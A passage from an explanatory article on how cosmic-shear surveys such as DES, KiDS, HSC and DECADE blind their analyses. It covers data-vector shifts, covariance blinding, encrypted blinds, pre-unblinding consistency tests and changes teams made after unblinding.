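If the data depend linearly on the parameters, using the reference introduces no error. Then d(θ) = a + Mθ, where a and M are fixed, so d(θ + Δ) − d(θ) equals MΔ for every θ. The change in the data vector is the same whether it is calculated from the reference or from the true parameters, and the blinded vector is exactly what the survey would have measured in the shifted universe.

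Real predictions curve, so the two steps differ. To leading order, each entry is wrong by an amount of this size:

error ≈ d″ · Δ · (θ_true − θ_ref)

Here d″ is the curvature, the second derivative of the prediction with respect to the parameter. The error is zero if there is no hidden shift, if the truth equals the reference or if the prediction has no curvature. Otherwise, the fit can absorb part of the error by moving the parameters a little further than Δ. This part is harmless, since the blind still works if the answer moves by 0.052 instead of the intended 0.050. The part that the parameters cannot absorb makes the fit worse. Chi-squared divides the squared difference between data and prediction by the square of the error bar σ, so the blind increases it by an amount that grows as Δ² · (θ_true − θ_ref)² / σ².

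### An example with two statistics

Suppose a survey measures two statistics, s² and s³, where s is the parameter of interest and its true value is 0.78. The blind-setter takes 0.80 as the reference and secretly shifts s by +0.05.

| | First statistic (s²) | Second statistic (s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, with true s = 0.78 | 0.6084 | 0.4746 |
| Predicted for s = 0.85 | 0.7225 | 0.6141 |
| Predicted for s = 0.80 | 0.6400 | 0.5120 |
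| Blinded value | 0.6909 | 0.5767 |
| s implied by the blinded value | 0.831 | 0.832 |

The analysts receive only the blinded values. They find an s of about 0.83 from both statistics and conclude, correctly, that the two agree. If they had expected 0.83 from the CMB, the result would seem to confirm it, but they would know that the blind might have produced the match. If the blind-setter had altered only the first statistic, the analysts would have found 0.831 from the first and 0.780 from the second.

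Real errors can still be detected after blinding. Suppose a calibration mistake raises the second statistic to 0.5120, so that it implies s = 0.80 while the first implies s = 0.78. After blinding, the two imply 0.850 and 0.831. The gap shrinks only from 0.020 to 0.019, so a test that would have caught the mistake in the true data will almost certainly catch it in the blinded data.

The values 0.831 and 0.832 differ because the predictions are curved. If they were straight lines, both values would be exactly 0.83. The disagreement grows with the hidden shift and with the distance between the truth and the reference. If the shift were 0.10 and the true s were 0.76, the blinded statistics would imply 0.865 and 0.869, about four times as far apart. With only one statistic there would be no disagreement, because some value of s would always fit it exactly.

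Muir and colleagues also considered multiplying each entry by the ratio of the two predictions. They generally prefer adding the difference, because multiplying also rescales the noise and behaves unpredictably where a prediction is close to zero.

They expect the method to improve as surveys become more precise. If the error bars halve, the blind-setter can usually halve the hidden shift, and better earlier measurements should also halve the likely distance between the truth and the reference. The blind then adds only a quarter as much to chi-squared. This may fail when earlier experiments disagree, because the team then needs a shift large enough to cover the whole disagreement, however small its own error bars are. Muir and colleagues note that an experiment that precise could at least settle the disagreement.

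### Testing it on simulated surveys

Muir and colleagues tested the method for DES's analysis of its first three years of data, and DES used it again for the six-year analysis. For the test, Muir's team computed 100 noiseless simulated data vectors, each from a different set of true parameters. A noiseless vector fits its true parameters perfectly, so its chi-squared is zero before blinding and any increase afterwards comes from the blinding. They drew the hidden shifts at random, within ±0.12 for sigma8 (about three times the expected error bar) and ±0.5 for w. In the main test, the true values of sigma8, w, Omega_m, the Hubble constant and the five galaxy bias parameters varied around the reference values by about as much as the survey's expected errors.

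They decided that the blind should add less than 30 to chi-squared, a threshold based on how much chi-squared varies by chance. With 457 data points and 27 fitted parameters, there are 430 degrees of freedom, so the chi-squared of good data has a standard deviation of about the square root of 2 × 430, or 29. A blind below this threshold could still matter in a close case. The first-year DES analysis required chi-squared divided by the degrees of freedom to be below 1.4. Adding 30 to chi-squared raises that ratio by 0.07, so a sound data set at 1.35 could narrowly fail.

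In the main test, all 100 vectors stayed well below 30. One of them had a hidden shift of −0.117 in sigma8 and +0.314 in w, and its chi-squared rose by only 1.86. The shifts in the fitted parameters covered about the same range as the hidden shifts, so the blind could move the answer far enough to keep analysts from steering toward a result they expected. Adding noise to the same vectors increased the scatter slightly but did not change the conclusion. The chi-squared values are upper limits, because a search through 27 parameters can stop before it finds the best fit.

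The harder test used the same hidden shifts but let the nuisance parameters vary much further from the reference. Muir and colleagues drew the calibration errors evenly from within three standard deviations of their expected values, and the galaxy bias parameters from the full range the priors allowed. The blind then added more than 30 in four of the 100 cases. All four combined a large hidden shift with true parameters very far from the reference, where the curvature causes the most error.

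This could happen without any single parameter being absurd, because many moderately unlikely values together put the truth at a distance equivalent to about 50 sigma, given the errors DES expected. Muir and colleagues concluded that a sensible reference would keep the real analysis away from such cases. They had built the harder test to find where the method breaks down, so its failure rate of four in 100 is a poor guide to how often the method would fail in practice. A survey with different statistics or wider priors would need its own tests.

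Even when the blind raises chi-squared only slightly, it can have other side effects. In two cases from the main test, it unintentionally pushed the galaxy bias parameters against the edges of their priors. Analysts normally treat this as a sign of a problem with the data or the model, so the blind could cause a false alarm. Muir and colleagues suggest that one designated person could look at the same data with a different hidden shift. The blind-setter could also prepare several versions with references in different parts of the parameter space, and the team could accept the data if any version passed. Sound data would probably pass in the version whose reference was closest to the truth, while a real fault should make every version fail. But each extra version also makes it more likely that faulty data will pass by luck.

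### Every consistency test presupposes a model

Two statistics can disagree because someone made a mistake or because the model that connects them is wrong. In the example above, the analysts assumed that the second statistic grows as s³. Suppose it actually grows as s to the power 2.8. If the true s is 0.78, the first statistic would imply 0.780 and the second 0.793. A team with precise enough measurements would fail its own test and start looking for a mistake that did not exist.

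Muir and colleagues point out that this affects nearly every test, because two measurements can be compared without a model only if they measure exactly the same thing, such as the strength of one particular pattern in the CMB at one frequency. They give supernovae as an example where a model is needed. A team might split its supernovae into a near half and a far half, fit LambdaCDM to each and require the results to agree. A disagreement points to an error if LambdaCDM is right, but correct data can also disagree if LambdaCDM is wrong. The discovery of dark energy was in effect a failed test of this kind, because a model without a cosmological constant could not fit near and far supernovae together.

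Even a null test that looks purely technical depends on the model. To a good approximation, lensing stretches galaxy images around or towards concentrations of matter, without producing a swirling pattern. Cosmologists often treat swirling patterns, called B modes, as a sign of faulty shape measurements, but the intrinsic alignment of galaxies and some changes to the theory of gravity can also create them. The test therefore requires any B modes to be small enough for the allowed models of alignment and gravity to explain.

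A team therefore has to decide before blinding which models it regards as possible, and so which comparisons are checks and which are results. The hidden shift also has to stay within those models. DES blinded w, so it had to judge the blinded vector against a model in which w can vary. Fitting LambdaCDM, which fixes w at −1, to the same vector could give a bad fit even if the data were good. If a collaboration makes agreement between two probes a condition for unblinding, it cannot then present their agreement as a discovery, and it may delay or discard a real disagreement.

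### Altering the error estimates instead

Analysts need the data vector, the model and the covariance to find the best-fitting parameters. Sellentin (2019), in *A blinding solution for inference from astronomical data*, proposed falsifying the covariance and leaving the measurements unchanged.

The covariance affects the answer because it determines how much weight each measurement receives. Suppose two measurements of s give 0.76 ± 0.02 and 0.80 ± 0.04. If their errors are independent, the best estimate is 0.768. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it drops to 0.747, below both measurements. The errors then tend to rise together, and by twice as much in the second measurement, so the second is most likely higher because both are too high. A plot of the two points with their error bars looks the same in both cases, so someone who wants to move the answer can change the correlations without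 changing the plot.

In Sellentin's method, the person setting the blind chooses an origin, which should lie near the true best fit, and a target, where the blinded fit should end up. The program first combines the data points into new quantities with independent errors. For each quantity i, it calculates how far the measurement lies from the prediction at the origin, e_i, and at the target, t_i, both in units of the error. It then rescales the quantity by b_i = e_i / t_i and writes these factors into the covariance. This gives the target exactly the chi-squared that the origin had before.

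An analyst who roughly knows the true covariance might be able to reverse this calculation, so the program disguises the changes. It keeps the factors close to 1 and rescales them so that their product is 1, which preserves the overall size of the error region. It then moves some of the altered elements part of the way back to their true values, by random amounts, inverts the matrix and does the same again. The seeds of the random numbers are the key. Further small changes can restore features that an analyst might remember, such as the size of the error bars or the sign of a correlation. Finally, the blind-setter checks that the answer still moves as intended.

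The blind-setter can also choose the chi-squared of the false result. Sellentin recommends this because many researchers wrongly guessed that the KiDS-450 version with the lowest chi-squared was the true one.

Sellentin demonstrated the method on the 130 data points of KiDS-450. With the other cosmological parameters fixed, the true covariance gave an Omega_m of 0.2 and a sigma8 of 0.838, and the altered covariance gave 0.275 and 0.755. This raised S8 from 0.68 to 0.72, a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. The changes needed to shift the result are smaller when there are more data points. For a typical shift in a fit with six parameters, the average factor would be about 0.96 with 130 points and 0.99 with the 457 in the simulated DES vector.

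Lifting this blind takes little computing time. A fit produces thousands of sample points in parameter space, each with a weight. If the team has stored the model's prediction at each point, it can multiply each weight by the ratio of the true probability to the blinded one. The method of Muir and colleagues requires running the fit again. Reweighting works well only if the blinded samples cover the region where the true answer lies, so Sellentin advises checking this carefully and suggests hiding one true analysis among the false ones.

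Covariance blinding works only if the blind-setter alone has access to the code that computes the covariance, since an analyst who could run it would obtain the true fit. Muir and colleagues note that the change to the covariance depends on the measured data, and that it guarantees the same chi-squared only at the chosen origin and target. If the true parameters lie elsewhere, a consistency test might come out differently, so they wanted to see numerical checks over the full range of parameters. Loureiro, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Smokescreen*, call the method elegant but hard to apply, because teams build their covariances in different ways, using formulas, simulations or resampled data.

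Sellentin's demonstration also bears on the S8 tension, because the altered covariance moved the KiDS-450 result into agreement with Planck. No element had to change by more than about 27%, and the largest changes were concentrated in the correlations between the most distant redshift bin and the nearer ones. Sellentin stresses that there is no evidence of such an error in the real KiDS-450 covariance. But real covariances are always approximations, and blinding does not prevent a mistake in one from producing a wrong S8.

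### Locking the true data away

If the whole team has the blinding code, any analyst can find the shift in the data vector by running the code on a vector of zeros, because it adds the same numbers to any input. Muir and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their method still relies on trust and self-control. DES made accidental unblinding less likely by running the blinding script automatically whenever someone measured the correlation functions. Muir also described a layered scheme for the three-year analysis, in which DES altered the galaxy shapes, shifted the data vector and added offsets to the parameters. The team can remove one layer to check its work while the others still hide the answer.

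Smokescreen is a public program that Loureiro and colleagues wrote to shift the data vector for the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. It computes the shift with the same model code that the analysts will use for their fits, because otherwise the blinded data could disagree with the model for no physical reason. It then encrypts the file that contains the true data, deletes the unencrypted original by default and puts the key in a separate file, which a blinding committee can keep.

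Encryption does not keep the shift itself secret. Smokescreen records its random seed in the blinded file so that others can later reconstruct how it produced the shift, but an analyst with the seed and the settings could do this before the planned unblinding. The design guards mainly against accidental unblinding, which is also the purpose Loureiro and colleagues give for the encryption.

They tested Smokescreen on a simulated LSST data vector with 415 entries, using two opposite shifts in w and in the amplitude of the early unevenness of matter, which sets sigma8. The true w was −1, and the two blinded versions gave −1.09 and −0.90, close to the intended −1.1 and −0.9. The quality of the fit hardly changed. But the simulated universe had the same parameters as the reference, and the method is exact in that case, so the test confirmed that the software works as designed but could not measure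 how much error the curvature adds. The fit also varied only three parameters, and the collaboration plans a fuller study. KiDS is already using Smokescreen for its next combined analysis.

A KiDS team had meanwhile built its own encrypted blind. In a second paper under the title *KiDS-Legacy*, Linke, Porth and colleagues (2026) measured a third-order statistic of cosmic shear, which depends on the shapes of galaxies in groups of three. Two-point functions measure how strongly the density of matter varies, and the third-order statistic measures how lopsided that variation is. The variation is lopsided because gravity gathers matter into a few very dense clumps and leaves large regions between them that are slightly less dense than average. The two kinds of statistic depend on different combinations of sigma8 and Omega_m, so using both helps to separate the two parameters.

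The team blinded the third-order data vector because altering the galaxy shapes could not hide the result. Wright and colleagues had already unblinded the same shapes in 2025. Someone outside the core team acted as blind-setter and created a public key, which encrypts files, and a private key, which is needed to open them. The blind-setter gave the team only the public key. The team's software read the true data vector once and encrypted it immediately.

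The software also drew three random shifts in sigma8 and Omega_m, one of them zero, and encrypted the list. It applied each shift with the formula of Muir and colleagues and gave the analysts the three resulting vectors. One was therefore the true vector, as in the KiDS catalogue blinds, but the analysts could not identify it without the private key.

Linke and colleagues ran their consistency tests on all three versions. They compared the northern and southern parts of the survey, left out the smallest scale, and left out groups of redshift bins in turn. The splits all agreed to within 1 sigma. The team also tried different models of intrinsic alignment on all three versions and found that ignoring baryonic feedback lowered Omega_m by about 1 sigma. They could measure the effect of each choice without knowing which version was real.

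The encryption could not stop someone from measuring the statistic again. The measurement took 250 hours of processor time, which anyone with the catalogue and a modest computing cluster could manage. Peeking this way would have required deliberate effort, whereas a forgotten line of code can reveal the true values when a parameter offset hides them.

The team could also compare each version with the two-point result from the same galaxies, which was already public and agreed with Planck better than earlier KiDS results had. An analyst could have suspected that any version that clashed with it was false. The blinding therefore depended on the false shifts being small enough to look plausible beside the two-point result. After unblinding, the S8 values from the two kinds of statistic differed by 0.3 sigma. Together they gave an S8 of 0.806, with an error of about 0.024, within 1 sigma of Planck.

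## Tests and thresholds before unblinding

Once a collaboration has hidden its result, it needs rules for when it may look. The six-year 3x2pt analysis by DES, released in January 2026, began with three blinds: a secret rescaling of the galaxy shapes, a secret shift in the data vector and hidden values for the fitted parameters. The team lifted them in that order, each after its own tests had been passed. Abbott and colleagues give two reasons for this protocol. Earlier results had weakly hinted that LambdaCDM might fail, which could have tempted analysts to steer towards or away from that conclusion. Blinding also forces a large collaboration to write down how it will recognise inconsistencies in its data, and to deal with them before it knows the answer.

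### The shapes and the data vector

To blind the galaxy shapes, the program multiplied η = tanh⁻¹(e), where e is the ellipticity, by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1. It used η because η can take any value from zero upwards, while e cannot exceed 1. Multiplying an ellipticity of 0.95 directly by 1.1 would give 1.045, which is impossible and would reveal that the factor was above 1. Multiplying η by 1.1 instead changes the ellipticity to 0.965. The same factor changes an ellipticity of 0.2 to 0.219, so ordinary galaxies change by nearly the full 10%.

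The team worked with the rescaled catalogue until it passed a suite of null tests. One test requires the estimated lensing distortion to be uncorrelated with the blur from the air and the telescope. Rescaling does not interfere with such tests, because a true correlation of zero stays zero and any other correlation is multiplied by the same factor as its error bar.

After removing the secret factor, the team still had a data vector shifted by the method of Muir and colleagues. It ran further null tests on each of the three kinds of correlation function. It also had to settle every measurement and astrophysical modelling choice before seeing the true vector. The scale cuts were among the choices that reduced the signal most. For cosmic shear, the team predicted the data vector with standard, zero and extreme baryonic feedback. It then raised the minimum angles until the zero and extreme predictions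 differed from the standard one by less than 5 in chi-squared. For the lens galaxies, it discarded separations below about 42 million light years in clustering and 28 million in galaxy-galaxy lensing. The cuts, together with a correction for poorly known mass close to the lens galaxies, lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the final data from 302 to 95.

The team ran no parameter fits on the shifted data vector, probably because the shift is only approximate. Simulations by Muir and colleagues showed that it can raise chi-squared and push galaxy bias parameters against the edges of their priors, so a fit to the shifted data could fail because of the blind. The margin was small enough for this to matter. The data that DES finally used had a chi-squared of 654 for 588 degrees of freedom, which sound data would exceed about 3% of the time. Adding 17 to chi-squared would have lowered that to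 1%, and Muir and colleagues had been willing to let a blind add up to 30.

DES therefore ran its fits on the true data vector and hid only the resulting parameter values. As described earlier, this lets analysts compare the true vector with the CMB prediction. The team had to make all its choices first so that this risk would be acceptable.

### The posterior predictive test

Most of the tests at the last stage rest on one statistic. In a Bayesian fit, the posterior is the probability of each set of parameter values after the data have been taken into account. Suppose the program has fitted the model to one part of the data, D_c. It can then predict another part, D_t, by averaging over the posterior:

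P(D_t | D_c) = ∫ P(D_t | D_c, p) · P(p | D_c) dp

Here p stands for all the parameters. In effect, the program draws a set of parameters from the posterior, uses them to simulate a noisy measurement of D_t, and repeats this many times. Δ_PPD is the fraction of simulated measurements that are less probable than the real one. A value close to zero means the model almost never produces data as improbable as the real data, while a value close to one means the model fits the data suspiciously well.

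Suppose a fit to cosmic shear predicts that a clustering measurement should be 0.80. Uncertainty in the parameters gives the prediction an error of 0.016, and the measurement has noise of 0.012, so the combined error is 0.020. If the team measures 0.84, about 4.6% of the simulated values lie further from the prediction, so Δ_PPD is 0.046. If it measures 0.86, Δ_PPD is 0.003. DES set the threshold at 0.01, which for a single number corresponds to a measurement about 2.6 standard deviations from the prediction. The real tests treat hundreds of correlated numbers together.

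When D_t and D_c are the same data, the statistic measures how well the model fits. DES tested the fit to cosmic shear alone, to clustering combined with galaxy-galaxy lensing, and to all three together. It tested cosmic shear with two models of intrinsic alignment, and the full combination both in LambdaCDM and with w free to vary. When D_t and D_c differ, the statistic measures how well parts of the data agree, for instance how well cosmic shear and clustering together predict the observed galaxy-galaxy lensing. DES made seven such comparisons, a condition for unblinding that its three-year analysis had not included.

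The team decided in advance that failing one comparison, the prediction of clustering from the other two statistics, would not stop it from unblinding. In simulations, this comparison often gave a very small Δ_PPD even when the simulated data were consistent, because of the projection effects described earlier. An exemption made after seeing the real data fail would have been indistinguishable from an excuse.

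That left eleven tests, each of which sound data would fail about 1% of the time. If the tests were independent, sound data would fail at least one about 10% of the time. The tests share much of their data, so the real figure is lower, but probably well above 1%. A collaboration therefore has to expect occasional false alarms and decide how it will respond.

A model can also fit the data well despite a fault if a nuisance parameter has shifted to absorb it. The team therefore compared posteriors with priors for the nuisance parameters that describe redshift errors, shape calibration and magnification (the change in lens galaxy counts that occurs because foreground matter brightens the galaxies and spreads them out). Simulations or outside data had already limited each of these parameters to a narrow range. If the fit pushes one to the edge of its range, either the calibration is wrong or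 the parameter is compensating for an error elsewhere. The team judged this by eye and set no numerical threshold.

If everything passed, the team still had to recompute the covariance, which depends on the cosmology, because it had first used an assumed one. The protocol required it to use the best-fitting cosmology this time, still without seeing the values, then repeat the fits and check Δ_PPD again before revealing the parameters.

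### The failure of lens bin 2

The first attempt did not get that far because four of the eleven tests failed. The table gives Δ_PPD for these tests in the main analysis, which assumes a constant galaxy bias in each bin, both with all the data and after the team removed the second of its six bins of lens galaxies.

| Test | All data | Without lens bin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to cosmic shear | 0.162 | 0.153 |
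| Fit to clustering and galaxy-galaxy lensing | 0.032 | 0.173 |
| Fit to all three | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| Fit to all three, with w free | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Galaxy-galaxy lensing, predicted from the other two | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| Cosmic shear, predicted from the other two | 0.004 | 0.049 |

Cosmic shear uses no lens galaxies, so the small change in the top row probably reflects numerical scatter between runs.

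Lens bin 2 contains 1.3 million galaxies with a mean redshift of 0.435. The team describes the uncertainty in each lens bin's redshifts with three patterns of error, and the fit adjusts the amount of each. For bin 2, the amount of the leading pattern had moved towards the upper end of its allowed range. This corresponds to a narrower bin than the calibration had found, with fewer galaxies near redshift 0.25. A magnification parameter in lens bin 6 had also moved away from its prior, but less severely.

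The team suspected the redshift calibration and tried several changes. DES calibrates redshifts partly from colours and partly from how its galaxies cluster around others with known redshifts. Allowing larger errors in the clustering method did not change the redshifts of bin 2, and dropping that method left the disagreement about as large. The team then tripled the widths of the priors on bin 2's redshift errors and on the magnification parameter in bin 6. This raised Δ_PPD for the full fit from 0.006 to 0.01, just at the threshold, but it also moved bin 2's redshifts by more than 5 sigma from the result with the original priors.

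The three patterns of error were new to the six-year analysis, so the team also tried the older description, which shifts a bin's redshifts and stretches or squeezes their distribution. With that description, Δ_PPD was 0.007. The fit raised the bin's mean redshift by about 0.015 (2 sigma) and reduced its width to about 0.8 of the calibrated value (5 sigma from the calibration). The new description was therefore not the cause.

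The team also suspected the covariance, because a change of a few percent in its size can raise Δ_PPD from 0.001 to 0.01. They knew that their covariance used an older formula for the clumping of matter and ignored intrinsic alignment. But the choice of formula changed some elements by less than 2.5%, and intrinsic alignment hardly affected chi-squared, so neither could explain the failure.

Bin 2 had also passed an earlier check on the calibration. When the same lens galaxies produce lensing signals in two source bins, the ratio of those signals depends almost entirely on distances, so it tests the redshifts without assuming how much matter there is. DES measured these ratios for its two nearest lens bins and two farthest source bins, and the results agreed with the calibration.

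Abbott and colleagues investigated most of the pipeline, including three rounds of fitting with the parameter values hidden, but could not identify the cause. They suspect the galaxies' colours, because DES has long had trouble at these redshifts. Features in a galaxy's spectrum move from one filter to the next there, and galaxies at different distances can look alike. The lens sample may be especially vulnerable because the team selects its galaxies partly by their estimated redshifts. Abbott and colleagues add that earlier DES analyses may not have been precise enough to reveal the problem.

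The team removed every data point that involved bin 2 and repeated the tests. All eleven passed, and the team then unblinded the results. It had already planned to measure the effect of the removal after unblinding, and the effect was small. Restoring the bin shifts S8 by 0.12 sigma, and Omega_m and sigma8 by about 0.4 sigma each. Some other choices shift S8 more. Describing the redshift errors in the older way shifts it by about 0.5 sigma, and leaving out the clustering method shifts it by 0.7 sigma.

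### Whether dropping the bin was a post hoc decision

Abbott and colleagues write that a detailed analysis plan had set out in advance how decisions would be made, "which prevented any post hoc decisions". One can object that removing data until the tests passed was itself a post hoc decision, because the team made it after seeing which tests had failed.

The objection has merit because passing the tests after removing the worst data is weak evidence that those data were faulty. With all the data, chi-squared was 737 for 645 degrees of freedom, a value that sound data would exceed 0.7% of the time. Removing bin 2 lowered chi-squared by 83 and the degrees of freedom by 56. Suppose that nothing was wrong with any bin and the total was high by chance. The excess would then be spread across the data, and removing an average lens bin would lower chi-squared by about 65, with a variation of about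 11 between bins. Removing the worst of the six would typically lower it by about 80, which is close to the observed 83 and would have been enough for the remaining data to pass. This rough estimate treats the six bins as equal in size and independent.

The better evidence against bin 2 is that a fit with more freedom moved its redshifts 5 sigma from the calibration, which is very unlikely to happen by chance even in one of six bins. Galaxy-galaxy lensing also disagreed with the other two statistics so strongly that Δ_PPD was zero to three decimal places. These findings justify distrusting the bin but don't show what is wrong with it.

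Because consistency tests assume a cosmological model, a bin that disagrees with the others could be a sign that LambdaCDM is wrong. DES's test with w free to vary makes this less likely, because the full data failed that test too. It would also be strange for new physics to distort the lens galaxies around redshift 0.44 but not those in the neighbouring bins, at 0.31 and 0.62. But the agreement DES reports between its three statistics is partly a result of its own rules.

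The team also used its judgement elsewhere. It kept lens bin 6, whose magnification parameter still conflicts with its prior in the final fit, because it considered the data now consistent enough. In a variant with a more detailed model of how galaxies trace matter, predicting galaxy-galaxy lensing from the other two statistics gave a Δ_PPD of only 0.004 after the team removed bin 2. Abbott and colleagues describe this as a narrow miss and report the variant's results anyway. The variant is not their main analysis, and its S8 is almost identical to the main result. Still, a plan that prevented every post hoc decision would have included a rule for narrow misses.

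Even so, the plan still guarded against confirmation bias. None of these decisions required anyone to know S8, and the tests behind them measured agreement within the data, whatever the parameter values. An analyst who wanted a higher S8 would not have known from the tests whether removing bin 2 would help. The protection was weaker than at earlier stages, however, because the data vector was no longer shifted, and an analyst who compared it with the CMB prediction could have guessed where S8 lay. The team had planned to make no more choices after removing the shift, but the failure of bin 2 forced it to make one. It published the failed tests and the result with the bin restored, so readers can judge the decision.

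A future plan could list, in order, the permitted responses to a failure, such as widening a prior, changing how an error is described and removing a bin, and limit the number of attempts. It also needs to fix the threshold in advance, because the threshold's value can decide the outcome. If DES had required 0.05 instead of 0.01, the final data would have failed the comparison between cosmic shear and the other two statistics, at 0.049.

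More than one reasonable analysis can also pass the tests. In a companion paper on cosmic shear alone, Abbott and colleagues report results from two models of intrinsic alignment. Both models pass the test of fit comfortably, but their values of S8 differ by 0.015, about one error bar.

### Rules for what happens after unblinding

The Hyper Suprime-Cam team agreed on a stricter rule for its third-year cosmic shear analysis. According to Li and colleagues, the team would publish its results whatever they were, and nobody could change the analysis method after unblinding. The promise to publish matters because blinding alone does not stop a team from withholding results it dislikes.

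The HSC team also guarded against the kind of guess that analysts could have made in the last stage of the DES analysis. It did not compare its measured correlation functions with the predictions of any known cosmology, or its parameters with the results of other surveys. When it ran consistency tests, it subtracted the main result from each test's result and displayed only the differences. An analyst could see, for example, that leaving out one field raised S8 by 0.01, but could not see the value of S8 itself.

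HSC also removed data, cutting a region of about 20 square degrees that produced significant B modes. The team knew the probable cause, because the region had unusually sharp images but few exposures, and the model of the telescope's blur fitted poorly there. To handle doubts about redshifts in its two most distant bins, the team instead set a wide, flat prior on the redshift errors and let the relative strength of cosmic shear in the four bins determine them. Under the no-change rule, it had to settle this prior before unblinding. The fit placed both bins farther away than the initial calibration had. DES had tried a looser prior on bin 2, but the data still barely reached the threshold.

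A ban on changes makes unblinding a commitment, but it leaves open what to do about a plain mistake. After submitting its paper, the DES team found that parallel copies of its fitting program had used slightly different values in the correction for mass close to the lens galaxies, when all should have used the same one. The error moved the parameters by less than 0.02 sigma, so the team kept the original numbers and described the error in a footnote. It also recomputed the covariance after unblinding, with baryonic feedback and intrinsic alignment included, and found no significant shift. For errors this small, it makes no difference whether the rules allow corrections. For a large one, the HSC rule, read literally, would require the team to publish a number it knew to be wrong. Conley and colleagues avoid this problem by advising teams to correct the mistake and publish the result with and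 without the correction.

Before unblinding, DES also agreed on a test to run afterwards. Projection effects depend on where the true parameters lie, so the team could measure them properly only once it had a best fit. It planned to simulate noiseless data at the best-fitting values, fit them in the usual way and see how far each reported parameter moved from its input value. Any parameter that moved by more than 1 sigma would need a caveat and could not appear as a key result in the abstract. None moved that far, and the largest shift was 0.83 sigma, for S8 in the variant with w free and the more detailed description of galaxies. Without this rule, the team could have decided which results to emphasise after seeing them.

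The DECADE project took its analysis choices largely from earlier work. It measured 107 million galaxies in images that many separate programmes had taken with the DES camera, over 5,412 square degrees outside the DES area. Anbajagane, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV*, set out the blinding procedure, the criteria for unblinding and the results of the unblinding tests before they present any cosmology. Three earlier papers cover the checks that come before the fits:

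- The team ran null tests on the shape catalogue and tested the measurement software on simulated images.
- It calibrated the redshifts from colours and checked them against the clustering method.
- It validated the fitting pipeline and measured the effect of the uneven image quality, which it found to be no larger than the precision of the data.

DECADE measured shapes and redshifts with the methods of the three-year DES analysis, though it rewrote and retested most of the software. Those methods were developed for another part of the sky, so nobody could have tuned them to the DECADE data. Both analyses could still contain the same mistake, and the DES team knew its own result when it published the methods. Anbajagane and colleagues compare the two surveys to particle physics, where separate collaborations run their own blind analyses of collider data and a discovery is more convincing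 when both find it. Because DECADE and DES cover different parts of the sky, the noise in their measurements is independent. Comparing them is therefore a stronger check than comparing the results of the HSC teams, which worked blind to one another but on the same galaxies.

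## Leaks, costs and changes made after unblinding

Anbajagane and colleagues write that the surveys that began in the 2010s, such as DES, KiDS and HSC, have used blinding fairly successfully, "with minimal-to-no analysis changes made post-unblinding". For them, this makes the agreement between the surveys significant. If the teams had adjusted their analyses after seeing one another's answers, they would tend to agree whether or not they were right.

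The appendices of the survey papers partly support this view. S8 rarely moved much after unblinding, but the teams changed more than the phrase suggests, and in one case they replaced a whole sample of galaxies.

### The covariance in the first DES analysis

For its first-year analysis, published in 2017, DES measured galaxy shapes with two separate programs. According to *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, the programs' developers compared correlation functions from the two only after both catalogues were final, and then only in blinded form. According to the 3x2pt paper of the same title, the team defined its robustness checks in advance and ran them while blind. But the team changed the covariance after unblinding.

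The change concerned shape noise, the scatter that arises because galaxies have different shapes of their own. Its contribution to the variance of a correlation function is proportional to

σ_e⁴ / N_pairs

where σ_e is the scatter of the ellipticities and N_pairs is the number of galaxy pairs at that separation. The team replaced an estimate of N_pairs with the actual count, and used a separate σ_e for each redshift bin.

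The usual estimate of N_pairs assumes that every galaxy has neighbours on all sides, but galaxies near the edge of a survey don't. In a square field 10 degrees across, the estimate is about 14% too high for pairs 1 degree apart, so the error bar from shape noise should be 7% larger. At 4 degrees, 46% of the expected pairs are missing and the error bar should be 36% larger. Teams also cut holes in the map around bright stars and faulty images, which removes more pairs.

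The scatter also varies between bins. It was 0.25 in the nearest bin and 0.28 in the second, compared with 0.27 for the whole sample. Using 0.27 everywhere would make the shape-noise error bar 17% too large in the nearest bin and 7% too small in the second.

DES could have caught the problem while it was still blind. The team had simulated catalogues for testing parts of the covariance, but it did not examine the relevant check in time. The protocol had kept the parameters hidden, but its list of tests required before unblinding was incomplete.

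Underestimating the noise affects the apparent quality of the fit more than it affects S8. If every error bar were 10% too small, chi-squared would be 23% too high. A sound data vector with 430 degrees of freedom would then give a chi-squared of about 531 instead of about 430, more than three standard deviations too high. The real effect is smaller, because shape noise is only one part of the covariance. S8 changes only to the extent that correcting the noise changes the relative weights of the measurements.

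The same error affected a rival survey, KiDS. *Survey geometry and the internal consistency of recent cosmic shear measurements* (2018) reports that the DES analyses had underestimated shape noise by 10–30% on most scales, and applies the correction to KiDS-450. LambdaCDM then fitted the KiDS data significantly better. Combined with a correction to the angles assigned to the data points, the noise correction also brought the KiDS result closer to both DES and Planck.

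The KiDS-450 blind could not have exposed the fault, because a wrong count of pairs affects all three versions of the catalogue alike. The correction could not be blind either, since everyone knew by 2018 that the KiDS-450 result was low. Counting the pairs inside a known mask does leave little room for preference. But people look for errors when a result is surprising or fits poorly, so errors in an unsurprising result with a good fit may last longer. The 2018 paper is cautious about the improved agreement, calling the complete overlap between DES and KiDS "likely coincidental".

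### The lens galaxies in Year 3

The three-year DES analysis, published in 2021, had a more serious problem. The team had planned to use a lens sample called redMaGiC, made up of bright red galaxies whose colours give unusually precise redshifts. After unblinding, it found that the lensing signal of these galaxies was weaker than their clustering implied. The cause was still unknown at publication. The team switched its main sample to MagLim, which selects galaxies by brightness and contains many more of them. The model fitted MagLim poorly when the team included the two most distant of its six redshift bins, so the team dropped those bins, also after unblinding.

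These decisions mainly affected the 3x2pt analysis, but they also affected cosmic shear, because the DES shear analysis included the ratios of lensing signals between source bins, which help to calibrate the redshifts. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021), the paper on data calibration, reports that switching lens samples shifted S8 by 0.3 sigma. It attributes most of this shift to a change in the fitted strength of intrinsic alignment, which the ratios also help to determine. The error bar is about 0.024, so the shift is around 0.007, roughly a tenth of the gap between the DES value of 0.759 and Planck's 0.832.

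The team made the switch because of a mismatch within the data, and the two lens samples gave consistent values of S8. But it chose after seeing the results, so readers have to rely on its stated reasons. Blinding would have avoided this problem if the mismatch had appeared earlier. DES added its tests of agreement between the three statistics only for the six-year analysis, where they let the team remove lens bin 2 before it knew S8.

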